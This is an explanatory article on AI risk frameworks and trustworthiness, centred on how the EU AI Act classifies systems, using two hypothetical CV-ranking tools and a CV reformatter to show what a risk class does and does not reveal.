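# Frameworks for classifying and managing AI risk, and their limits for assessing trustworthiness

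## Risk, trustworthiness and the frameworks that deal with them

An artificial intelligence (AI) risk framework is a written scheme for sorting AI systems by the harm they could do, or for managing that harm. The European Union has put one into law. Canada's federal government runs one as an online questionnaire, standards bodies publish others for organisations to adopt, and some developers of the most capable AI models have written their own. The systems they cover range from spam filters to diagnostic software in hospitals. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an AI system as any machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

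Most of these frameworks address risk, and many also aim for "trustworthy" AI. The two ideas overlap but are not the same, and a framework about risk can leave the question of trustworthiness largely open. Anyone deciding how far to rely on a particular system therefore has to distinguish between them.

### Risk and its parts

Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. For someone who cycles to work through an icy winter, the harm is an injury from a fall. Its likelihood is the chance of such a fall over the winter, and its severity could range from a bruise to a broken hip. Studded tyres make a fall less likely, and a helmet makes a head injury less severe. The risk that remains with both in place is the residual risk.

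The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. If a cyclist has a 2 in 100 chance of falling in a winter and a fall means ten days off work, the average loss is 0.2 days per winter. Tyres that halve the chance of a fall reduce this to 0.1. But a 20 in 100 chance of losing a single day also comes to 0.2, and many people would not consider the two risks equal. NIST calls risk a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, but does not prescribe a formula.

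The same NIST framework covers harm to individuals, groups, organisations, society and the environment. The people harmed are often not the users; job applicants, for example, do not use the software that ranks their applications. NIST leaves risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its goals, to the organisation and whatever law binds it, so two employers can reach opposite decisions about the same residual risk. NIST also points out that failing to measure a risk properly does not show that the risk is either low or high.

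### What trustworthiness means

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for information technology from two international standards bodies, defines the term as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". "Verifiable" covers both measurement and demonstration by objective evidence, so a system that behaves well does not meet the definition if nobody can demonstrate that it does. The term applies to organisations as well as to products and data, so there can be good evidence that a company is trustworthy but hardly any about its products.

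This definition needs two changes before anyone can use it to assess a system. First, it should count only justified expectations, and it should include those of the people the system affects. Otherwise, a hiring tool could qualify as trustworthy by verifiably meeting an expectation an employer might have, that it quietly weed out older applicants. Second, it should allow for degrees, because "ability" suggests a yes or a no, whereas NIST describes trustworthiness as a concept that "ranges across a spectrum". With both changes, trustworthiness is the degree to which someone can show that a system meets the justified expectations of those who rely on it or whom it affects.

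Trust differs from trustworthiness because people may trust a system that does not deserve it. NIST warns that people often assume AI systems are more objective than humans, whether or not they are. Researchers do not always distinguish trust from trustworthiness. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched the proceedings of two leading AI ethics conferences and screened 235 articles containing the word "trustworthiness"; 43 met their criteria for engaging with the concept. They found that the word is used in the wider literature both for an attribute that a system really has and for an observer's perception of it. They also concluded that research favours technical attributes, such as robustness, over the social setting in which people use a system, and that the concept is "contested" and shaped by those with the power to define it. The definition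 above treats trustworthiness as a real attribute, but the dispute remains because somebody has to judge which expectations are "justified".

### Two lists of properties

Nobody can measure trustworthiness directly, so assessors break it into properties such as accuracy, robustness (holding up when conditions change), fairness, security and explainability. ISO/IEC give fifteen examples, from accountability to usability, and add that which ones apply depends on the context and the product. The fifteen do not include fairness or explainability. This omission is understandable in a vocabulary for information technology in general, but it would be a serious gap in a list used to assess a tool that ranks people.

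Two lists written specifically for AI have seven entries each. The older one comes from an expert group that the European Commission convened. According to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The group finalized the text after a public consultation that drew more than 500 comments. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) sets out the seven practical requirements into which the group translated those three principles. The other list is the seven "characteristics" in the NIST framework.

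| Subject | EU expert group's requirement | NIST characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Working correctly and safely | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Personal data | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Openness and explanation | Transparency, which includes explainability | Explainable and interpretable; transparency sits with accountability |
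| Answering for results | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Equal treatment | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | No separate entry |
| Wider effects | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate entry |

The lists cover mostly the same topics but group them differently. The expert group has a single requirement for everything from accuracy to resistance against attack, where NIST has three characteristics. One of these, "valid and reliable", is the base for all of NIST's other characteristics. Validity means evidence that the system meets the requirements of its specific intended use, and reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Only the European list has separate requirements for human oversight and effects on society.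 NIST covers them elsewhere, for instance in its advice on human intervention when a system cannot correct its own errors.

Some entries also need to be defined more precisely before anyone can test them. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (NIST, 2023) distinguishes transparency, which concerns what happened in a system, from explainability, which concerns how it made a decision, and interpretability, which concerns why it made that decision and what the output means to the user. The chapter also separates fairness from the absence of bias. For example, a system's predictions may be roughly balanced across demographic groups even though people with disabilities cannot use it. Accountability belongs largely to the people and institutions around a system, so testing the software alone could not establish it.

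It is harder to determine how the characteristics combine. NIST holds that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which suggests that they should not be averaged, since excellent security does not make up for unfairness. On the same page, however, NIST accepts that some characteristics will not matter in a given setting and that improving one can damage another. For example, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse. An assessor must therefore decide which characteristics matter for a particular use before looking for the weakest, and NIST leaves that decision to human judgement.

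The American list may also change. According to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released for public comment a draft successor called the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0. The table lists the characteristics from version 1.0.

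### Why risk and trustworthiness come apart

Irigoyen and colleagues note that a spam filter is a standard example of a minimal-risk system under the EU's AI Act. If a filter wrongly hid 1 in 50 genuine messages, its owner would be unwise to rely on it, but the risk would still be low because the usual harm would be a late reply.

Suppose that a system for guiding surgical instruments fails in 1 operation in 10,000, and that its makers have years of evidence for the figure. It fails 200 times less often than the filter, and surgeons have good reason to rely on it. Its risk can still be high, because even a rare failure could kill a patient.

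Risk and trustworthiness affect each other. NIST expects that work on the characteristics of trustworthy AI will reduce risk, and that neglecting them will make harm more likely and more serious. But risk also depends on how a system is used, how many people it reaches and what safeguards surround it. An employer who starts automatically rejecting the bottom half of a tool's ranking of job applicants, instead of treating the ranking as a suggestion, raises the risk without changing the tool. Some critics argue that EU law conflates the two ideas by treating trustworthiness as acceptable risk.

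### Two hiring tools

The difference is easiest to see between two systems that do the same job. For example, an employer receives far more applications than its recruiters can read and is choosing between two AI tools, A and B. Each tool reads and ranks the applications for a vacancy, and the recruiters use the ranking to decide whom to interview. The tools come from different companies, each of which is a provider, meaning that it develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The employer is the deployer because it uses the system.

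Tool A identifies strong candidates better than the other tool when their CVs resemble the ones it learned from. It does worse with people who have had career breaks or who trained abroad. Its ranking can change when an applicant submits the same CV in a different layout, and it gives no reasons. Its provider updates it often.

Tool B misses more of the strong candidates. But it treats different groups more evenly, its rankings hardly change when the layout does, and it lists which parts of each application counted for and against the applicant. Its provider rarely changes it. Neither provider has tested what happens when an applicant hides instructions to the software in a CV.

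Which tool deserves more trust depends on what the employer wants to trust it for, and an overall verdict of "trustworthy" on either would leave out information the employer needs. A fine-grained assessment reports each property separately and by degree, with its uncertainty, for a stated version and context of use. Reporting properties separately makes Tool A's unevenness visible alongside its accuracy. Reporting by degree matters because both tools are fair and accurate to some extent, and the employer's choice depends on how fair and how accurate each one is.

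The version matters most for Tool A because a test report from the spring may describe software that the provider has since replaced. NIST points out that even without an update, the data behind a system can change in ways that affect how well the system works.

For a hiring tool, context means the vacancy, the applicants and the way recruiters use the list. A tool's results on applications for engineering jobs are weak evidence of how it will perform for warehouse jobs. For this reason, NIST wants every accuracy figure to come with details of the test method and a test set that represents the conditions of expected use. It also cautions that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation. Where a system replaces or assists human work, NIST calls for a human baseline. For hiring tools, that baseline is how well recruiters pick candidates themselves, which few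 employers will have measured.

Part of the uncertainty about a tool's accuracy depends on the number of test cases. If a tool judges 90 out of 100 test applications correctly, its true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 84 to 96 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 9,000 correct out of 10,000, the range shrinks to less than a percentage point either side of 90. More test cases do not remove all uncertainty, however. NIST reports a lack of consensus on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, and warns that people can oversimplify or game the existing measures. A fine-grained assessment also has to record that there is no figure for the hidden instructions in CVs.

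### Five kinds of framework

The existing frameworks mostly serve other purposes, and the clearest way to sort them is by the question that people use them to answer.

The EU's AI Act assigns systems to risk classes, largely according to the use the provider states for them. The class determines which legal duties the provider must meet before it may sell the system.

An impact assessment is a structured account, made before a system is used, of whom it could harm and how badly. Canada has had one since 2019 for federal projects that automate decisions about people. Officials fill out a questionnaire about the project. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, the answers produce a score that places the project on one of four impact levels.

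Some frameworks focus on whether a company or agency is managing its risks, and they set out processes for doing so. NIST's framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, another of these frameworks, is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI work. An auditor can certify such a system without testing any individual product.

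**How large is the risk?** Analysts identify how a system could cause harm, then estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm. This kind of assessment comes closest to the definition of risk, but it is hard to do well. Irigoyen and colleagues found that current approaches often remain theoretical or confined to one domain, with little validation across different organisations.

Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which companies build into many systems, test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks. A capability threshold is the level of such an ability at which the developer's own framework calls for stronger safeguards. Developers run these tests before the model is put to any particular use, so the tests can reveal a danger that no one intends, but they don't measure how well the model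 ranks job applicants for an employer.

Real documents often mix these kinds. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process, which includes estimating risks. The level that a Canadian project receives from its questionnaire also determines its required safeguards, which range from basic documentation at the lowest level to outside peer review at the highest.

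## Placing a system in a risk class under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, though many of its duties start later. In its overview *AI Act*, the European Commission describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. In practice, the provider determines a system's class by answering legal questions, mostly about what the system is for, rather than by measuring how risky it is.

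| Question | Provision | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Article 3 | Go on to the next question; if not, the Act does not apply |
| Does it involve a banned practice? | Article 5 | The Act prohibits it |
| Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs third-party assessment? | Article 6(1), Annex I | High-risk |
| Does its intended purpose include a listed use? | Article 6(2), Annex III | High-risk, unless an exception applies |
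| Does it meet an exception without profiling people? | Article 6(3) | Not high-risk, but the provider must document and register it |
| Does it, for example, talk to people or generate content? | Article 50 | Transparency duties, which can also apply to a high-risk system |
| None of the above | None | No duties tied to a risk class |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, gives the fullest official interpretation of which AI systems count as high-risk. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version yet, so details may change. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

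### AI systems and banned practices

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or recommendations. The word "infers" excludes ordinary software. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, leave out systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, such as a spreadsheet formula that gives applicants two points for each year of experience.

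Tool A learned from earlier CVs what a strong candidate looks like, so it meets the Act's definition of an AI system. Assume that Tool B also learned from examples. It meets the definition too, even though its provider rarely changes it, because an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to. If Tool B were a handwritten points table, the Act would not apply to it, even if it ranked the applicants in the same order.

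Article 5 comes next. The Commission counts nine banned practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
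- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places
- generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material

Several of these bans have conditions or exceptions attached. The ban on emotion recognition, for instance, leaves room for medical and safety uses.

The ban on emotion recognition in the workplace is the one most likely to apply to hiring software. It would cover a tool that scored applicants' enthusiasm from their facial expressions in a video interview. The ban applies only when emotions are inferred from biometric data. The European Commission counts a person's way of typing as biometric data, but not the content of the typed text, so software that only assesses the tone of a cover letter does not count as emotion recognition under the Act.

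Tools A and B read applications and do nothing on the list of banned practices. Tool A's weaker results for people who trained abroad could create problems under discrimination law, which applies alongside the Act, but they do not make the tool a banned system.

### Intended purpose

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence is what the provider states in the instructions for use, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. Foreseeable misuse is, by definition, outside the intended purpose. The provider assesses whether the system is high-risk before putting it on the market, and national market surveillance authorities supervise the assessment.

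The providers of Tools A and B sell them for ranking job applicants, so the tools' intended purpose is clear. A general assistant that drafts letters, writes code and can also rank CVs is harder to place in a risk class.

Under paragraph 12 of the draft's general principles, if a provider's documents present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the provider's material promotes it. For example, a provider could not rely on a clause forbidding use in recruitment while its website showed a recruiter using the system to shortlist candidates.

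The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the paragraph as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it "may set a high bar" for showing otherwise. It notes that many providers of general-purpose AI list recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions as uses of their products. The approach closes a loophole, since a provider could otherwise sell to recruiters while disclaiming that use in the small print. It also means that a provider who never thought about recruitment could end up with a high-risk system because its documents did not mention it.

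A deployer can also change a system's class. Suppose the provider of the assistant clearly excludes recruitment in all its material, but the employer uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway. Under Article 25, changing the intended purpose in this way can make the employer subject to the provider's duties. The same software would then be high-risk at this employer but not at a firm that uses it to write letters.

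The employer would also get little help meeting those duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, normally requires the original provider to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

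### Regulated products

Article 6(1) covers AI in products, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, that are already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A system is high-risk under this article if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. A conformity assessment is a check that a system meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. In a third-party assessment, an outside body does the check instead of the provider.

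This route is meant to cover systems like the surgical guidance system described earlier, and the Commission's overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. Other cases are less clear because some product laws let a manufacturer choose between an outside assessment and its own check against official standards. The recitals of the 2026 amendment preserve that choice, so including high-risk AI in a product does not automatically require an outside assessment. Osborne Clarke considers the Commission's reading of the assessment condition "expansive" and expects it to bring in substantially more systems.

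Tools A and B are not products under any of these laws, and no machine depends on them for its safety, so this route does not apply to them.

### Listed uses and the exceptions

Annex III covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The Act gives each high-risk area its own closed list of uses, so a system is not high-risk just because it belongs to one of these areas. Software that looks for discriminatory wording in job advertisements, for example, relates to employment but is not on the employment list, because its purpose is not to recruit or select anyone.

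Point 4(a) of the annex covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular those used to place targeted job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, and evaluate candidates. The Commission justifies including them on the grounds that these decisions affect careers and livelihoods, and that recruiters have power over candidates.

One example in the draft closely resembles Tools A and B. The system compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters scores or a list of the "top 5 candidates", which they may override. The Commission still classifies it as high-risk because the scores and rankings are a primary input to the decision. Human involvement cannot take any use off the list of high-risk uses, because it does not change what the system is for. The provider of Tool A could not avoid the high-risk class by writing in its manual that a recruiter must approve every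 rejection.

Article 6(3) then allows a provider to exempt a system with a listed use if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
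- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files before an assessment begins.

The Commission wants providers to interpret these conditions narrowly, in light of the general principle that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption has no further test of how much harm a system could do, so a system that meets a condition may be exempt even though the Commission accepts that "certain risks might remain".

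Neither hiring tool meets any of the four conditions. The Commission does not count scoring and ranking as narrow procedural tasks because they involve a value judgement. Recruiters have not completed an assessment that the tools could improve, and the tools do not look for patterns in past decisions. Their work is also more than preparatory because they produce a specific evaluation of each case.

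The tools would be high-risk even if one of the conditions did fit, because a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or health. A tool that ranks applicants meets this definition because it processes their CVs automatically to predict how well they would do a job. The rule makes sense given the reason for the exceptions, which is that some systems have no real influence on decisions about people. Profiling already involves a judgement about a person, and the rule removes the need to establish how much weight recruiters give that judgement.

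A hiring tool can lose the exemption for profiling people other than the applicants. The Commission describes a tool that checks whether recruiters are departing from past hiring patterns. Such a tool could qualify for the exemption under the third condition, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Sorting people by age, sex or height does not necessarily count as profiling; it depends on whether the purpose is to predict something or draw conclusions about them.

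Both tools are therefore high-risk. None of the differences between them played any part in reaching that result.

### Transparency duties and everything else

For a system that is not high-risk, the last question is whether Article 50 applies. Among other things, this article requires providers to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark AI-generated content in a machine-detectable form. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, reported that the Commission published guidelines for these duties on 20 July, less than two weeks earlier.

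A system can have these transparency duties and also be high-risk, although the duties are often described as a separate "limited risk" class. A chatbot that answers applicants' questions about parking at the office has only transparency duties. If it also interviews the applicants and scores their answers, it is high-risk as well, and it still has to be clear to them that they are talking to software. Tools A and B do not talk to applicants, so that duty does not apply to them.

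Most AI systems, such as spam filters, fall into none of these categories. All providers and deployers of AI, whatever the system's class, must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, and data protection and consumer law continue to apply. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025) labels this group "not regulated", which is therefore slightly inaccurate.

### A tool that only reformats CVs

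A third hiring product illustrates the boundary between risk classes. It uses a language model to convert CVs of any length and layout into a standard template, and it gives no scores or recommendations.

A tool that puts CVs into a standard format without evaluating applicants is an AI system because it infers which words are a job title and which are a qualification. It doesn't do anything that Article 5 bans, and it is not a regulated product. Its use is arguably on the Annex III list, since the Commission interprets "analyse and filter job applications" broadly. But the Commission regards converting file formats, or putting degrees into standard categories, as a preparatory task if the software gives the results no evaluative weight. The tool processes personal data but doesn't profile applicants, because it doesn't evaluate them, so it qualifies for an exemption from the high-risk class.

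The draft has a similar example, a tool that organises information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search. The Commission exempts it, describing its work as a narrow procedural task but citing the provision on preparatory tasks. The tool would be exempt under either provision.

To use the exemption, the provider must write down, before the tool goes on the market, what the tool is for, which condition it meets and why it does not profile people. The provider must also register the tool in an EU database, where an employer thinking of buying it can check the entry. Authorities can ask for the written assessment and can fine a provider who has misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties.

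A small change to the product could end the exemption. If the template included a box headed "relevant experience", the software would have to select what was relevant to the vacancy, which comes close to assessing whether a candidate fits the job. Omitting details as unimportant would raise a similar problem. A change to the search function could also end the exemption, because the Commission classifies a tool as high-risk if it searches CV databases by recruiters' criteria and generates a shortlist. Recruiters using the exempt database do the selecting themselves, but a version that showed the "best matches" first would do part of that for them.

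Whether a CV reformatter is exempt also depends on what the employer connects it to. The Commission treats several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person. Tool A's ranking can change when the layout of a CV does, so a reformatter placed in front of it could move applicants up or down the list and would no longer be exempt. If the employer had bought the two products from different companies and connected them itself, it would be harder to decide who was responsible for the combination. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibilities pass along the AI supply chain.

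### The 2026 amendment

The Digital Omnibus on AI is the first substantive amendment to the Act. Its official title, as given in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), includes the date it was signed, 8 July 2026. Parliament did not vote until 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June, so the adoption date of 29 May given by European Parliament Research cannot be right. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

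It mainly postponed the high-risk duties, mostly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates for the classes are now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; marking of generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
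| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The December 2027 date applies to Tools A and B. They may also qualify for a grace period for systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules apply. If the provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model by then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

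This could place the two tools under different duties for the first time. Tool B's provider rarely changes it and might stay outside the high-risk duties for years. Tool A's provider updates it often, and the first update that significantly changed its design would make all the duties apply. The difference would depend on when the tools were changed, and nobody would have compared how they treat applicants.

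The amendment also changed the contents of the classes. It added a ninth ban, on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems that their providers intend for this purpose, as well as a general image generator if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. Applying the ban therefore requires evidence about what a system can produce and how well its safeguards work, which most of the classification does not require.

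The amendment narrows the definition of a safety component, which matters for the product route. A component counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count, but a driver's convenience feature would if its malfunction could cause a crash. The amendment also excludes products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as their use of the radio spectrum.

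Machinery has moved to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where an existing safety law gives equal or better protection, so that the Act's overlapping duties can be limited.

Providers who use an Article 6(3) exemption must still register their systems, but with less information than before.

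### How often the class is unclear

There is little published evidence on how reliably people apply these tests. The best-known figures come from *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit. The institute tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies under the draft law. It found 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent low-risk, but could not tell for the other 40 per cent. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been between 18 and 58 per cent. The Commission had originally expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk.

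Many of the unclear cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement or product safety. The figures are partly out of date, because the institute did its work before the Act's wording was final and long before the 2026 guidelines. They also don't measure how often two people would classify the same system differently, or how often a provider chooses the wrong class. The institute looked at a selection of systems, so the percentages may not hold for AI in general.

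The guidelines work through dozens of examples, which should settle many of these doubts, though some examples create new ones. In discussing credit scoring, the Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, whom Annex III protects. It then says that a system scoring the owner of a business with no separate legal identity does not evaluate a natural person if the system uses only business data. Two careful providers of credit software could easily reach different conclusions about a self-employed plumber who uses one bank account for both business and personal finances.

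### Categories in South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a comparable category called "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if it is used in a listed area and may significantly affect, or endanger, people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The areas include energy, drinking water, health care, transport, loan screening and hiring. Tools A and B are in a listed area, but their class would also depend on how significant their effect is, which the EU's list settles in advance for most systems. Businesses must check whether their own AI is high-impact, and they can ask the science ministry to confirm the result. The Korean law has no equivalent of the EU's class of banned practices.

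Colorado's 2024 law, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, classed a system as high-risk if, once deployed, it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. These included decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Narrow procedural tasks were exempt, much as they are in the EU. Both hiring tools would have qualified because recruiters rely on the ranking to choose whom to interview. But the Colorado test was based on what happened after deployment, while the EU test starts with the provider's documents. A general assistant that an employer used to rank applicants would have been high-risk in Colorado regardless of what its provider had written about recruitment.

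## What a risk class does not say about a system

Suppose an employer is choosing between two hiring tools, A and B, that are both high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Tool A is less accurate for people who have had career breaks, and women have more of these than men. As a result, Tool A passes over well-qualified women much more often than equally qualified men, while Tool B treats the two groups almost the same. The employer can't learn this from the tools' risk class, which is the same for both.

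Because the class depends mostly on the intended purpose, Tool A would stay high-risk whether its provider fixed the problem with career breaks or the next update made it twice as bad. The class distinguishes ranking applicants from filtering spam, but a buyer has to compare tools that do the same job, and the class provides no basis for ranking those.

A lower risk class does not show that a system works well either. The CV reformatter described earlier falls outside the high-risk class because it does not evaluate people, but it could still garble the foreign qualifications in one CV out of ten.

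### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

The gap would matter less if the Act dealt only with risk. But Article 1 gives the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI as one of its purposes, so people may take compliance as evidence that a system deserves their trust. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the EU arrived at this position by equating trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They reconstruct the reasoning from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act and the documents that led up to it:

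- The Commission wanted people to use AI more, and in 2020 it identified lack of trust as a main obstacle.
- To ensure "a high level of trustworthiness", the proposal required high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before they reached the market.
- The standard behind that assessment was the acceptability of risk. The proposal banned practices with unacceptable risks and required the residual risks of a high-risk system to be acceptable.
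- A system therefore counts as trustworthy once someone has judged its remaining risks acceptable.

Article 9 of the final Act keeps the requirement that residual risk be acceptable and leaves that judgement, which is partly about values, mostly to the provider. The Act does not specify how many qualified women a hiring tool may pass over before the risk becomes unacceptable. Tool A's provider and a woman the tool ranked too low could sincerely disagree about whether its accuracy makes up for its unevenness.

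The people a system makes decisions or predictions about have no formal say in the assessment of its risks. Laux and colleagues point out that the proposed EU AI Act defined roles for providers, users, distributors and inspecting bodies, but none for these people. The adopted Act lets people complain to an authority and, in some cases, demand an explanation of a decision, but both rights apply after the provider has decided which risks are acceptable.

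The critics also object that a verdict given before a product reaches the market comes too early to settle whether it is trustworthy. In their view, trustworthiness has to be established and maintained through repeated checks, communication and accountability, and it depends on the institution using a system as well as on the system itself. Tool A's assessment, for example, could not show whether a particular employer's recruiters would follow the tool's ranking blindly.

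Laux and colleagues searched two research databases in April 2022 to find out what makes people trust AI in public services. They kept 71 of the 541 papers they found. Of these, 38 were mainly about what should count as trustworthy and 33 were mainly empirical. They discussed 13 of the first group and 9 of the second in detail, choosing papers about citizens' trust in institutions.

Findings on how much people trust algorithms are mixed. In one study, people gave more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from humans, including experts. In another, US residents trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones. In a Japanese experiment on care plans, more people preferred a plan made with AI when they were told that a human remained involved in the decision.

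The Japanese result worries the critics because such a reassurance could raise trust even if the human has almost no influence. For example, an employer could truthfully tell applicants that a recruiter reviews every ranking, even if the recruiter changes only one in a thousand. This would increase the applicants' trust without making the process more trustworthy.

This evidence is of little use for understanding European job applicants, because the review covers only the public sector and reports that none of the empirical studies had participants from the EU. (One of the nine drew on work that UK public bodies published in 2016, when the UK was still a member.) But the argument about acceptable risk doesn't depend on these findings, because it concerns what counts as trustworthy under the law, regardless of what people trust.

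Most people cannot examine an AI system themselves, so they have to rely on someone who can. Laux and colleagues conclude that well-placed trust requires explanations that lay people can understand, ways of holding developers and users to account that are used in practice, and impartial intermediaries. They doubt that the proposal's outside assessors would be impartial enough, since developers could choose their assessor and would pay its fees, giving it a reason to please them. For hiring tools, the adopted Act has the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside assessor.

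Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*, read the law more favourably. They describe the Act as using risk to assign "proxies of trustworthiness", such as the CE marking that shows a high-risk product conforms. Regulators oversee the marking so that buyers can rely on it without repeating the checks, which is a reasonable division of labour. But if Tools A and B both carry the marking, the employer can conclude from it only that each provider has declared its tool compliant, which doesn't help in choosing between them.

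### Categories that nobody measured

A different objection is that the classes are a poor guide even to risk. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) accepts that stricter rules should apply to greater risks, but objects that lawmakers drew up the list of high-risk uses in advance and that nobody assesses a system's actual risk before the list determines its class. The study acknowledges support from the technology industry association CCIA Europe.

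A risk class can overstate or understate the risk a system poses. Software that finds duplicate files can fall under a high-risk use because of where someone uses it, and its provider then has to document why it is exempt. The provider of a health app that does not legally count as a medical device may have almost no duties under the Act, even if bad advice from the app could injure someone. The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process, but only after the system has been classified using the list, so a finding of low risk cannot change the class.

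Ebers also finds little evidence behind the list. The Commission relied heavily on a public consultation with closed questions and suggested answers, and it conceded that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. The Act sets out criteria for adding new uses to Annex III, but no official document explains how they were applied to the original entries. Parliament and the Council then added further categories with little or no justification. Ebers concludes that the list is a political compromise and largely arbitrary.

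The Commission's reason for including recruitment, that hiring decisions affect people's livelihoods, is poorly documented, but this does not show that recruitment software is harmless. It does make it hard to read the classes as measurements, because nobody compared the harm done by hiring tools with the harm done by, say, insurance software and found the two to be on the same level.

Ebers wants the Commission to use its existing powers under the AI Act to amend Annex III and issue guidelines, relying on evidence and weighing benefits against risks. EU medical device law already allows such a trade-off. For example, a manufacturer may defend a diagnostic system that cannot explain its results if the system's greater accuracy benefits patients enough. It is unclear whether the AI Act permits the same argument.

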